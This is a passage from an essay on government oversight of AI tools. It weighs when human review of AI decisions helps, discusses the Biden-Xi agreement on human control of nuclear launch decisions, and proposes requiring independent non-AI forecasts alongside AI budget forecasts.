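The same reviewer improves the accuracy of the weaker tool but reduces that of the better one. To improve the better tool's accuracy, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6 percent of its correct decisions. Reviewing every decision therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI improves.

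Review can still help if officials concentrate on cases where they have information the tool lacks. People who appeal often supply that information, such as the payslips that were missing from the tax records in Robodebt. Review also serves purposes other than accuracy, as the Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders showed.

A government that keeps its limits may also lose to a rival without them. This risk matters little for benefits and visas, because no rival gains much if a Dutch official takes an extra day to check a claim. It matters far more for defence, where the existing limits mostly do not apply.

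Rivals sometimes accept the same limit when each fears what the other might do without it. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check what advice the other's leaders receive, so the agreement protects human control of the final decision better than it protects the judgment behind it. Among EU members, a shared law makes such limits easier to accept, because each government knows that the others must follow it too.

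### A limit that would cover advice

Some laws already regulate the advice behind a policy. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body. Legislators wrote the rule to stop ministers from choosing optimistic forecasts, and they could extend it to AI. For example, a finance ministry that used an AI forecast would also have to publish one its economists had made without AI, and explain any large difference.

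Such a rule would have kept the imaginary finance ministry's old model in use. It would cost a few salaries and would not stop the ministry from using the better forecast, so competitors without the rule would gain little advantage. Opposition parties, bond investors and the independent forecasters themselves would also have reason to defend it.

The weak point is enforcement. An economist short of time could ask a chatbot for the supposedly independent forecast, and two forecasts from similar models would agree just because the models are alike. The independent body would need the right to inspect how the ministry made its forecast, and staff who could still make a forecast themselves.
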